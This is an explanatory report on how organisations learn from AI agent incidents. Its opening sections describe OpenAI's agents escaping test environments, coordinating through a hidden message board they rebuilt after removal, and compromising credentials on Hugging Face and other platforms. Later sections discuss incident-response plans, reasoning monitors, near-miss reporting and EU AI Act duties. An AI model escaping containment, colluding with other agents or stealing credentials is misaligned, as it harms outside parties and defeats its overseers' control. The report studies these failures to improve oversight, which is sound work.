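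These accounts suggest two problems. The team that noticed the messages in May had information that the July response leaders lacked. The executives had the information they needed about monitoring, at least in outline, but chose to keep to the schedule. A shared incident database could help with the first problem. It would do little about the second unless someone other than the executive responsible for the launch date could stop a test.

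### What has OpenAI changed?

OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response. In the technical report, it says that unexpected agent behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The plan adds a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, to the company's existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It has four parts:

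1. Severity levels will determine which behaviours staff must escalate. Examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.
2. Reports from employees and automated monitors will go through a set process of assessment and escalation.
3. The plan will name the teams that must take part in a response.
4. It will also settle who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

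The first part addresses the late May gap most directly, because unauthorised coordination would count as a reason to escalate even if nothing had broken. The fourth would have mattered on July 7, when someone had to decide whether the evaluations could resume. But the published plan doesn't require responders to look for earlier sightings of the same behaviour. Bringing in more teams makes it more likely that someone will remember one, but that still depends on including a person who knows about it. OpenAI lists all this under the heading "Changes made", although much of the description is in the future tense.

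For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. A responder who is unsure must therefore stop the run. On June 27, the result would have depended on how the responder defined a false positive. The alert was accurate, so a strict reader would have paused the run, but someone else might have dismissed it because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. IANS advises companies to define in advance which actions, such as scanning or unauthorised use of credentials, make unexpected agent behaviour an incident.

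Critics also disagree about what kind of failure this was. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers mostly see a problem with how models behave, while security practitioners mostly see a company that skipped basic precautions. The essay finds merit in both views and calls for standards on how AI companies govern themselves. The same division may have existed inside OpenAI. A researcher who sees agents leaving each other notes might file it as odd model behaviour, while a security engineer who sees the resulting traffic might treat it as a network problem, and neither would necessarily think to contact the other.

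Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS adviser, objects that OpenAI tells other companies to learn from the incident but doesn't say what they should do. She thinks OpenAI should have funded a public working group on new practices. The criticism is a little harsh, since the technical report does recommend using several overlapping, independent security controls and testing them continuously. But the report offers little advice to companies that want to fix their own escalation process.

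OpenAI has also put more people and money into security. One unnamed source told The Indian Express that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In November, it announced another round of internal security testing with an outside company, Cathedral.

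Results so far are mixed. In September, the new safeguards failed to stop OpenAI's latest model from reaching the internet, and a review found earlier unauthorised access that had again gone undetected. But according to DT Next, OpenAI this time acted on its researchers' security concerns, pausing training of its most advanced models and deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How do disasters build up unnoticed?

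The sociologist Barry Turner studied the years before disasters, when warning signs exist but nobody puts them together. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared official inquiries into three British accidents. In one of them, at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and houses and killed 144 people. Three years earlier, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

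Turner called this stage the incubation period. Events that conflict with people's beliefs about the hazards accumulate, but they go unnoticed or misunderstood because each person has only part of the information. He found several recurring reasons for this, and two of them fit OpenAI well.

One reason is what Turner called a decoy, a well-defined problem that draws attention away from a more dangerous one. On July 5, responders faced a crashed service, stolen administrator rights and a specific vulnerability, and they fixed all three quickly and competently. The agents' habit of working together was harder to define and had no obvious patch, and it continued after the repairs.

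Turner also found that organisations tend to dismiss warnings from outsiders because they assume insiders know better. Security researchers at Hacktron told The New York Times that when they reported a way into OpenAI's systems in July, the company first objected to their methods. Its security chief called their efforts "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron's finding did not involve the agents, so it supports Turner's point about the company in general more than about this incident.

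Unlike the heap of waste in Turner's case, which didn't react when someone inspected it, the agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Signs that would once have accumulated over years appeared in under seven weeks, which leaves people much less time to connect them at a monthly meeting or quarterly review.

Turner worked backwards from disasters, which limits what his findings can show here. Investigators who looked hard enough would find ignored warning signs at almost any organisation. Showing that scattered warnings predict disasters would also require counting them at organisations that had no disaster.

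### How can information stay hidden when nobody hides it?

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines in detail why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's boosters failed, and seven astronauts died. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals for years. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule, as was commonly believed. She argued that the rules and routines themselves had made the danger hard to see.

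Diane Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is concealing anything. Specialists write for other specialists. Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, so managers see the conclusion without the doubts behind it. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Their own managers overruled them, and NASA's most senior officials never heard about the objection.

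This is probably the best explanation for the gap between late May and July 5. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the internal team concealed what it saw. The response leaders had no particular reason to ask for the information, and the team may not have known that the leaders needed it. The same thing can happen at an ordinary company. Suppose a logistics agent ships 30 parcels twice after a timeout, and the logistics team files it under "warehouse errors". A month later, the refund team's agent makes the same mistake, but the team searches for "duplicate payments" and finds nothing.

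Vaughan's other well-known idea is the normalisation of deviance. The original booster design allowed for no damage to the seals. When damage appeared and the shuttle still came back safely, engineers analysed it and decided that a small amount was acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers raised the limit again. Each step looked reasonable compared with the one before, although nobody would have accepted the final limit at the start.

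There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. The Decoder quotes an employee who told TIME that models had escaped their test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". But patching an escape means treating it as a fault, whereas NASA's engineers came to treat the damage as normal. At OpenAI, it may have become normal to patch an escape and resume without asking whether the escapes had something in common. The June 27 decision looks more like Vaughan's case, because responders knew about the behaviour and let it continue. But one decision doesn't establish a pattern, and OpenAI hasn't said whether on-call staff had made similar ones before.

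The executives' reply to the two employees fits Vaughan's theory less well. If the newspaper's account is right, they weighed a specific safety concern against a release date and chose the date, which is close to the explanation she rejected for Challenger. She might answer that years of pressure to ship had shaped what the executives considered a serious concern. That may be so, but we can't tell from a few reported emails whether it was that or a choice to accept the risk.

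### Why can a near miss feel like a success?

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge a near miss. Participants read about the manager of a fictional spacecraft project, whose decisions were the same in every version. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one. In a separate exercise, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk, and seemed to treat survival as evidence of safety.

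A safe outcome is usually weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each time an agent escapes its test environment, there is a 3% chance it harms another company. A lab would have a 40% chance of getting through 30 escapes without any harm (0.97 to the thirtieth power), and its staff could then believe that patching each escape was enough. The 40% figure also depends on the risk staying at 3%, but more capable models may do more damage each time they escape.

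OpenAI's decisions before the attack are consistent with this research. Nobody at the company knew of any harm to outsiders from the May internet access or the June scanning, and the work continued. The July 5 compromise is less clear, because responders treated it as a real incident and made real repairs before they resumed. Without knowing what they said to each other, we can't tell whether the lack of harm to outsiders reassured them or whether they thought they had fixed the problem. Dillon and Tinsley's participants also judged written scenarios, without the colleagues, deadlines or technical detail that on-call staff deal with.

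How people describe a near miss can change its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people became more careful when a description made clear how close the disaster had come, and less careful when it stressed that nothing had happened. An incident log could accurately describe July 5 as either "service rebuilt in under six hours, no customer data affected" or "agents controlled a shared service for eight days, and we found out when it crashed". Someone deciding whether to restart the evaluations would probably ask more questions after reading the second.

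## Which practices carry a lesson from one team to the rest?

Suppose that three weeks before the double refunds, a developer on another team watched an agent send a batch of payments, get a timeout and send the whole batch again. No payments had gone through the first time, so the accounts were correct and the developer went back to work. Nine teams own a total of twenty agents that use the same payment tool, and any of those agents could repeat a payment in the same way.

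Six practices could carry the warning to those teams. In this invented timetable, they differ in who learns that the tool can pay twice and how long it takes:

| Practice | Who learns that the tool can pay twice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss channel | The people who run the channel, then the platform team | About two weeks before the double refunds |
| Incident library | Anyone who searches for it | Whenever someone searches, which may be never |
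| Agent inventory | The owners of all 20 agents | The day the refund team confirms the cause |
| Failure-class owner | One person who follows repeated actions, then teams whose tools have the same flaw | A few days after the first report |
| Weekly cross-team review | Whoever attends or watches the recording | Up to a week after the postmortem |
| Fix in the shared tool | Nobody has to | The day the platform team switches it on |

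### A protected channel for near misses

Aviation has run a channel like this for 50 years. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

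The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps pay for it, but NASA runs it because NASA doesn't enforce the rules. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. An analyst may phone the person who filed it for details. Staff then remove everything that could identify that person and destroy the original report.

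People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot broke it unintentionally, reported it within 10 days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence. It is most useful for near misses, which people could easily keep to themselves.

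By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could act on them, about one for every 280 reports. Other lessons go into a monthly newsletter. NASA says reports also contributed to wider changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. But it acknowledges nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The record is good evidence that people will report and that reports can change procedures, but weaker evidence that the system makes flying safer.

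A company could copy much of this with little effort. The form needs only three fields: what the agent did, what could have happened, and a link to the trace. The people who read the reports shouldn't also set launch dates or write the reporter's appraisal. The company would promise not to use a report against its author unless the author caused the problem deliberately. If staff file 100 reports a month, and each takes 5 minutes to write and 20 minutes for each of two reviewers to read, the channel would take 75 hours of staff time a month, not counting investigations.

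Aviation reports take longer to write. PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh* cites a NASA estimate of about 30 minutes per report, or 50,000 hours a year across NASA's aviation and railway reporting systems.

A reporting channel fails if people don't use it. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites research showing that health care workers usually don't report a safety problem if they can fix it themselves. The developer who saw the repeated batch might likewise add a ledger check to one agent and tell nobody. Too many reports can also overwhelm the staff who handle them. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, the director of ASRS said that funding had been flat since 1997 while reports had reached record levels.

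### Why did hospitals learn less from more reports?

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) started a national system in 2003. By the time of *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, it held over 4 million reports, compared with the roughly 1.25 million that aviation's ASRS had collected since 1976. Yet *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that reviews have consistently found little sign that such systems improved patient safety. According to *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, the same harms, including falls and medication errors, recur year after year in many countries.

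These findings show that hospitals can collect a large number of reports and still have the same problems. They don't prove that the reports were useless, because hospital safety is hard to measure and depends on more than reporting.

Reporting was also expensive. A KevinMD article (2009) estimated that one US hospital spent $1.6 million a year in staff time on writing, reading and acting on reports. Nationally, it estimated 40 million hours for 30 million reports, which works out at 80 minutes each. According to the article, most of this work produced no useful insight.

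Critics argue that hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but not its use of investigators. At an airline, even a brief, possibly inaccurate report can prompt people with time and authority to find out what happened. Many hospitals instead asked for reports of almost everything and concentrated on sorting and counting them, and staff often heard nothing back. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* describes reporting systems overwhelmed by volume and suggests building them around learning within each hospital or clinic.

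Before asking for reports, a company should decide how many it can investigate. If it receives 100 a month and can investigate five properly, it should choose the five most serious or surprising and send a short answer to the people who filed the other 95. It can also ask for reports of particular warning signs, such as an agent repeating an action after an unclear result, and leave room on the form for anything unexpected.

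### What carries over to companies with agents?

Independence, quick screening and feedback should all work in an ordinary company. Immunity is harder to copy. A pilot faces a known penalty from a regulator that has agreed in advance to waive it. An engineer is more likely to fear a bad appraisal or embarrassment, and the company can't promise anything on behalf of a court or regulator. Confidentiality is also weaker when only three people work on an agent, because colleagues can guess who wrote the report. The promise not to punish reporters therefore matters more than hiding their names.

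Pilots also tend to be present for their own near misses, while an agent may have one when nobody is watching. And findings about agents can go out of date quickly, because a team might replace its model next month, whereas a confusing airport sign may stay confusing for years. Each finding needs to include the versions it applies to, and someone should test it again when those versions change.

Companies with agents have two advantages over airlines. A software fix can protect every user of a tool at once, without retraining anyone. Companies can also get better records more easily. John Allspaw, a specialist in learning from incidents, told The Pragmatic Engineer that no other industry has incident data as plentiful or detailed as the tech industry's. He said that investigating a near miss in aviation can require several approvals, and that the pilot may speak only with a union representative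 present.

### A searchable incident library

An incident library keeps reports from every team in one place, with the same fields. The most useful field is a standard description of how the failure happened. The refund and logistics teams could find each other's cases under a shared label such as "action repeated after an unclear result". Other fields can cover the tool, model and harness versions, whether anyone could undo the damage, and which fix worked. A reviewer should fill in most of them, since a long form discourages people from reporting.

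NASA's ASRS database is a good model. Staff combine multiple reports of the same event into one record and fully code only the reports that need further analysis. Through December 2023, NASA counted about 2,100 searches a month and about 3,270 monthly downloads of ready-made sets of 50 reports on a single topic. Many users evidently want someone else to choose the reports. A platform team could do this on a smaller scale by keeping a list of the five most useful incidents for each shared tool.

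An incident library helps only the teams that search it. Suppose 30% of teams search before connecting an agent to the payment tool, and half of those use search terms that find the refund case. Then 15% of all teams would find it. Standard fields might raise the share of successful searches to 90%, but only 27% of all teams would then find the case. Showing past incidents to everyone who requests a credential for the tool would reach far more teams.

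Allspaw says research has repeatedly shown that better search or wider circulation wouldn't solve the problem, despite the common belief that they would. He finds that most incident reports are "written to be filed, not to be read or learned from". Writers can't predict what will be new to a reader, and they leave out what they assume everyone knows. In the refund case, the writer might not mention that the payment tool can keep working after the harness stops waiting, because everyone on the platform team knows it. Someone from another team should therefore read the draft and mark whatever they didn't already know or couldn't follow.

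### An agent inventory

An agent inventory lets a company contact the people affected by a finding without waiting for them to search for it. Once the refund team confirms that the payment tool accepts repeat requests, the platform team looks up every agent with permission to use the tool and writes to all 20 owners that afternoon. It can do the same for a problem with a model version or a harness release.

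Without an inventory, the company may repeat a mistake described in AWS guidance that Cloudaware reproduces. One team replaces an outdated software library after it causes a long outage, but the other teams still use the old library and don't know they are at risk.

The inventory has to include tool versions. Chen and colleagues note in their review of agent security that outside developers write and distribute many of the tools agents use, and that public registries list tens of thousands of tool servers. The description a model uses to operate a tool can also change after a company has approved it, so an owner who checked the old version needs to know when a new one arrives.

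The inventory's main weakness is missing entries. If each agent has a 95% chance of being listed, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 agents that use the payment tool are listed (0.95 to the twentieth power). The platform team can reduce the gaps by issuing tool credentials only to registered agents, which also saves people from updating a spreadsheet. It should then compare the inventory with the payment tool's log of recent callers. Any unexpected credential in the log may belong to an unregistered agent.

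Owners may also ignore the message. The platform team should ask each owner to reply that the agent is fixed, that it isn't affected and why, or that a fix will be ready by a certain date. Until all 20 have answered, the company doesn't know whether the warning has reached everyone. Notices should go only to affected owners, because people who receive five irrelevant warnings a week will soon stop reading them.

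### A named owner for each failure class

A failure class is a group of incidents, from any team, that share a mechanism and could share a fix. The double refunds belong to the same class as the parcels shipped twice in the earlier logistics example. Searching the inventory for the payment tool would not reveal that the shipping tool has the same flaw. Someone who reads every report about repeated actions would probably notice the shared flaw when the second report arrived, and could ask the owners of other tools to check for it before a third incident.

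The person responsible for a class of failures maintains its shared regression tests, checks whether fixes have reached other teams, and counts repeat failures. This doesn't have to be a full-time job. If each of 12 classes took one day a month, the work would take 12 working days a month across the company.

Amazon has a partly similar role. *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (5)*, an AWS manager's personal account, describes "bar raisers" who help other teams improve their Correction of Error documents, Amazon's version of the postmortem. Someone who reads these documents from many teams is well placed to notice when a failure repeats. But helping a team write a better document is a smaller job than preventing the same failure on other teams.

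A failure-class owner without authority may notice the pattern but be unable to act on it. ASRS can't order anyone to correct a hazard either, so it alerts organisations that can. A failure-class owner similarly needs someone to escalate to. For example, if the shipping team declines to change its tool, a named executive could have a week to approve the work or accept the risk in writing.

The classes also have to be neither too broad nor too narrow to be useful. "Model error" might cover half of all incidents, but no single fix would help with most of them. "Timeout in the payment tool" is too narrow because it excludes the incidents involving parcels. A good test is whether one kind of change would prevent most of the incidents in the class.

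### Regular cross-team reviews

In a cross-team review, people hear about problems they wouldn't have known to search for. AWS's *OPS11-BP07 Perform operations metrics reviews* (2022) describes a team whose measurements are slowly getting worse, but not yet enough to cause an incident. If that team and the media team reviewed the measurements together, they could connect the change to what the media team was experiencing and deal with it early. GitLab's *Operational Excellence* describes a weekly meeting of this kind for engineering leaders and all engineering managers.

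At Amazon's weekly operations review, a spinning wheel chooses which team presents its measurements. AWS's *[O.CM.8] Hold operational review meetings for data transparency* explains that every team has to prepare because any team may have to present. The wheel is less suitable for spreading a particular lesson. If it chose one of 50 teams each week, the refund team would have a 35% chance (0.98^52) of never presenting in a year, so urgent findings need their own place on the agenda.

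Teams at AWS also present their Correction of Error documents. According to AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, each one contains a summary, the impact, a timeline, the measurements used, and questions about why the problem happened. Every action needs a priority, a responsible person and a due date. AWS gives 14 days as an example deadline and six to eight as an average number of actions. Teams write the summary last, so an outsider such as the chief executive can understand it without reading the rest. They can link to related documents, which helps readers notice a series of similar incidents.

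AWS says the process is not for assigning blame, but presenting can still be frightening. In *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (5)*, a manager recalls being terrified while presenting to 200–300 managers and engineers two months after joining the company. In *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (6)*, the same manager says teams commonly hold their own reviews first to avoid humiliation in the larger one. The pressure evidently makes people prepare, and the smaller reviews may catch problems early, but someone who fears humiliation might also keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss. This is one person's account and may not reflect how most teams feel.

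Large meetings take a lot of staff time and reach only the people who attend. An hour a week for 250 people adds up to 13,000 hours a year, about as much as six or seven full-time employees work. Amazon's retail business holds its own weekly meeting for a specific group of teams, and engineers discussed the March 2026 outages there. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, attendance is normally optional, though a senior vice-president asked staff to come that week. A lesson from the Cost Explorer outage in the cloud business would probably have had to reach those retail teams some other way.

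A company can start with a small, unofficial effort. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash describes how someone in the IBM chief information officer's 12,000-person organisation began by analysing a few incidents without official approval and sharing the results with the engineers involved. This grew into a monthly meeting with trained presenters. Nash believes that such work gives companies an advantage but says she has no data to prove it.

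Practice may teach people more than a presentation. The Pragmatic Engineer recalls that Uber trained new on-call engineers with a simulation of a past incident, and considers this far more effective than documents, though it has no data either. The refund team could similarly give other teams a simulated payment tool that times out halfway through a batch, so that each team sees what its own agent does.

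### Fixes in shared tools and defaults

Once the payment tool ignores repeated refund requests, a new developer who has never heard of the incident gets the same protection as the refund team.

ASRS has had similar results with physical hazards. In 2023, it sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. An airport representative replied that the area met standards but the airport would move, enlarge and repaint the "X" on a closed stretch of pavement. A clearer marking helps even pilots who never read the report.

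Shared fixes have better experimental support than the other five practices because Li tested one such fix, unique request numbers. Those tests covered only one kind of failure in simulated services.

Most of the work comes at the start, because the 20 agents have to send a number before the payment tool can reject requests without one. The platform team might spend a few weeks adding the number to the shared harness and finding agents that don't use that harness. Until the team turns on the rule, those agents can still pay twice, so their owners still need the warning.

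A mistake in a shared default also affects every team. For example, a tool that identified repeat refunds by order number alone would refuse legitimate second refunds from all 20 agents. The platform team should therefore test the change with several agents before applying it to all of them.

A fix that works silently is also easy to remove by accident. A year later, an engineer might see the check as unexplained code that slows payments. Chen and colleagues include "silent policy drift" among the governance failures that let weaknesses persist. If the code linked to the incident report, the engineer could find out why the check exists, and a failed regression test would stop the release if someone removed it anyway.

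### Should agents file reports themselves?

An agent could file a report as soon as something unusual happens, even at night, and attach the trace. Fear of punishment wouldn't stop it. Such reports would help with near misses, which people often don't see.

But an agent can report only the problems its model detects. The refund agent reported success, so it probably would not have filed a report.

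Agents could also file far too many reports. If they reported 1% of the runs in the earlier monitoring example, staff would receive 1,000 reports a day. ASRS received an average of 408 per working day in 2023 and had dedicated analysts to read them. If people's reports went into the same queue, reviewers might take weeks to find the one from the developer who saw the repeated batch.

The harness is a better source for events that a company can define in advance. It could file a report whenever an agent repeats a payment after a timeout, regardless of the model's output. At the timeout rate assumed earlier, that would produce at most about four reports a day. The agent could add a comment on anything the rule doesn't cover. These reports should go into a separate queue, where software groups similar ones before a person reads them.

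Reviewers should treat an agent's comment as untrusted text. It may repeat instructions that an attacker hid in a document, and those instructions could affect another agent that reads the report. Teams also need the same protection from blame for automatic reports as for the ones they write themselves. If frequent reports from its agents make a team look bad, its manager has a reason to switch them off.

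### How can a company tell whether it is learning?

These three measures follow a lesson after the first team finds it. The examples are invented:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence by failure class | Incidents in the class divided by the chances for one to occur | 5 duplicates in 200 timeouts last quarter; 6 in 600 this quarter | Someone may file a repeat under another class |
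| Time to the last fix | Date the last affected team is protected minus the date of the first finding | 19 agents protected after 10 days; the last after 94 | The list of affected agents may be incomplete |
| Share of reports answered | Reports whose author heard the decision and the reason within 10 working days, divided by all reports | 84 of 100 | An empty reply may count as an answer |

Duplicate payments rose from five to six, but timeouts tripled, so the rate per timeout fell from 2.5% to 1%. With so few cases, that fall could be due to chance. The company should note where each repeat happened. If the refund agent pays twice again, the fix probably failed, whereas the same failure in another team's agent suggests that the lesson didn't reach that team.

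The time to the last fix shows delays that an average would hide. The 20 agents in the example took 14 days to fix on average, which sounds acceptable, but one of them could still make duplicate payments for three months. The clock should start when anyone in the company first notices the problem, which in the refund case was the developer's near miss, three weeks before the incident.

The share of reports answered is the easiest of the three to improve, and it probably affects whether people keep reporting. An answer can be as short as "We tested this, and the tool already blocks it", but an automatic thank-you message doesn't count.

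Nash also suggests tracking how people use incident reports, including how many read them, link to them from code or attend reviews voluntarily. These figures are a useful measure of interest, but a widely read report may not lead to any changes.

### Why does average repair time mislead?

Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to recovery, the average time it takes to restore service. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. Most incidents are short and a few are very long, so one or two long ones can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one.

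*Measuring Incident Duration* repeats the idea with a typical spread of incidents, in which half last no more than 70 minutes but 5% last more than nine hours. The simulation compares a set of incidents with another set that is shorter by a known percentage, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant:

| True reduction in length | Incidents in each set | Chance of detecting it |
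|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before the improvement and 40 years after to reliably detect a 10% reduction in repair time. The largest of three companies in Davidovič's data had 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides by Nash, and would still need about 13 years of data in total. The simulation uses an average that long incidents distort less than an ordinary one. With an ordinary average and 100 incidents in each set, repair time would appear to increase in about a third of comparisons, even though incidents had become 10% shorter.

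Nash ran a similar simulation on real incidents from a collection of over 10,000 public reports. After a 10% cut in every incident's length, the average often made a company look as if it had improved much more than it had, or had become worse. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable result.

*Measuring Incident Duration* argues against those who would stop measuring repair time altogether, because the figures can still reveal very large changes and can be useful for comparing many companies. That seems right for outages with a clear beginning and end. The double refunds had no clear beginning or end, so they could count as lasting 52 seconds, the nine days until an accountant noticed, or the several weeks until the platform team changed the tool.

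Average repair time is also a poor measure of whether lessons spread, because it can fall when a company repeats a failure that staff already know how to fix quickly. Suppose a company has 10 incidents that take an average of 70 minutes to fix. It then has 10 more, all duplicate payments that staff know how to stop in 10 minutes. The average falls to 40 minutes, even though the company failed to prevent the same problem 10 times.

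### When is a rise in reports good news?

The number of reports depends on how many problems occur and what share people report. If near misses fall from 100 to 80 a month while the share reported rises from 20% to 50%, reports double from 20 to 40. A manager who sees only the total might ask teams to bring it down, and the easiest way to do that is to stop reporting. Datadog software engineers de Vesine and Luck warn that judging reliability work by raw incident counts or average repair time creates perverse incentives.

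Evidence from hospitals supports this caution. *Incident reporting and patient safety* describes monthly counts as largely uninformative, except as a sign of how willing staff are to report. The Croatian study cites research linking higher reporting rates with a stronger safety culture. In aviation, ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%. Far fewer planes flew during the pandemic, so the drop doesn't show that flying became 39% safer.

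A rise in reports can still be bad news, so a company needs separate evidence to tell whether failures are increasing or staff are reporting more of them. For the payment tool, it can use the automatic ledger comparison. If the comparison finds 30 duplicate payments in a month and staff reported 12 of them, the reporting rate is 40%. If that rate rises while the number of duplicates stays flat or falls, the extra reports are probably a good sign. Failures that don't show up in a ledger are harder to judge, so reviewers could check a random sample of runs each month and count how many of the problems they find had already been reported.

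## What should be reported outside the company, and to whom?

Once the platform team changes the payment tool, no agent at the retailer can pay the same refund twice. Agents at another retailer with a similar tool still can, and that retailer may not learn of the fault until it loses money. Whom to tell, and how much, depends on what each recipient can do with the information.

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | What the reporter risks |
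|---|---|---|
| Affected customers and third parties | Replace stolen credentials, correct records, recover losses | Compensation claims and lost business |
| Vendor of the model or tool | Change the product for every customer | A dispute over fault, and exposure of confidential traces |
| Regulators | Compare cases, demand documents, order a recall | An investigation, a fine or an order to withdraw the system |
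| Peer companies | Check their own agents for the same fault | A leak, or rivals who learn of a weakness |
| The public | Study the failure and press for better safeguards | Bad press, lawsuits and attention from attackers |

Companies should notify affected people first because they can still limit the damage. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those platforms could replace the credentials without knowing why the agents had acted. An early notice therefore only needs to cover what happened, what it affected and what the recipient should do. Customer lists don't include outsiders like these, so responders have to check the agent's trace for every outside system it contacted.

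Vendors have an established process for handling security flaws. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and then both publish. The flaw usually receives a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that users can check whether they have the fix. Pustozerova and colleagues list several CVE numbers for agent products, including one for EchoLeak. This process works well for a defect in one version of a product, but less well for a model that misreads a timeout in one run out of ten, because there is no faulty line of code to patch and the provider may regard the behaviour as ordinary unreliability.

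Regulators can see patterns that no single company can. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. Companies worry about the second aim. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that a report often leads to further regulatory action, which may include a product recall.

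### Who has to report under the EU AI Act?

The Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
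- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first, which is useful for agent failures because finding the cause can easily take longer than 15 days. An agent's actions can also lack an obvious location, so the provider may not know which country's authority to contact. In that case, the Commission's guidance uses the deployer's place of business,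 according to the law firm Freshfields.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Responders can probably still pause an agent, and they can test suspected causes on a copy. Editing the live prompt to see whether the failure goes away would be much riskier.

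It is less clear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays to technical standards and national oversight. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the postponed rules, but Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026.

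The wording of the amended *Article 113* supports Pustozerova and colleagues. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. However, Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, and it will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, or to those in regulated products until August 2, 2028. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, though it would be unwise to rely on that argument if its system had contributed to a death.

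Companies that only use high-risk systems, called deployers, will have duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duty in Article 73 passes to the deployer. A deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so these duties do not apply yet either.

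A company that builds an agent on a rented model may be both the agent's provider and its deployer. Article 73 covers systems "placed on the Union market", so it is debatable how far the article applies to an agent that a company builds only for its own use.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets a limit of two days for reporting a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These rules apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to a retailer that rents a model from one of them.

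### Which other laws can an agent failure trigger?

A company that merely uses agents is more likely to owe a report under laws that don't depend on whether AI was involved. Meghnagi and colleagues advise companies to work out within the first 30 days of an AI response programme which of these laws cover each of their AI systems. The main EU ones are:

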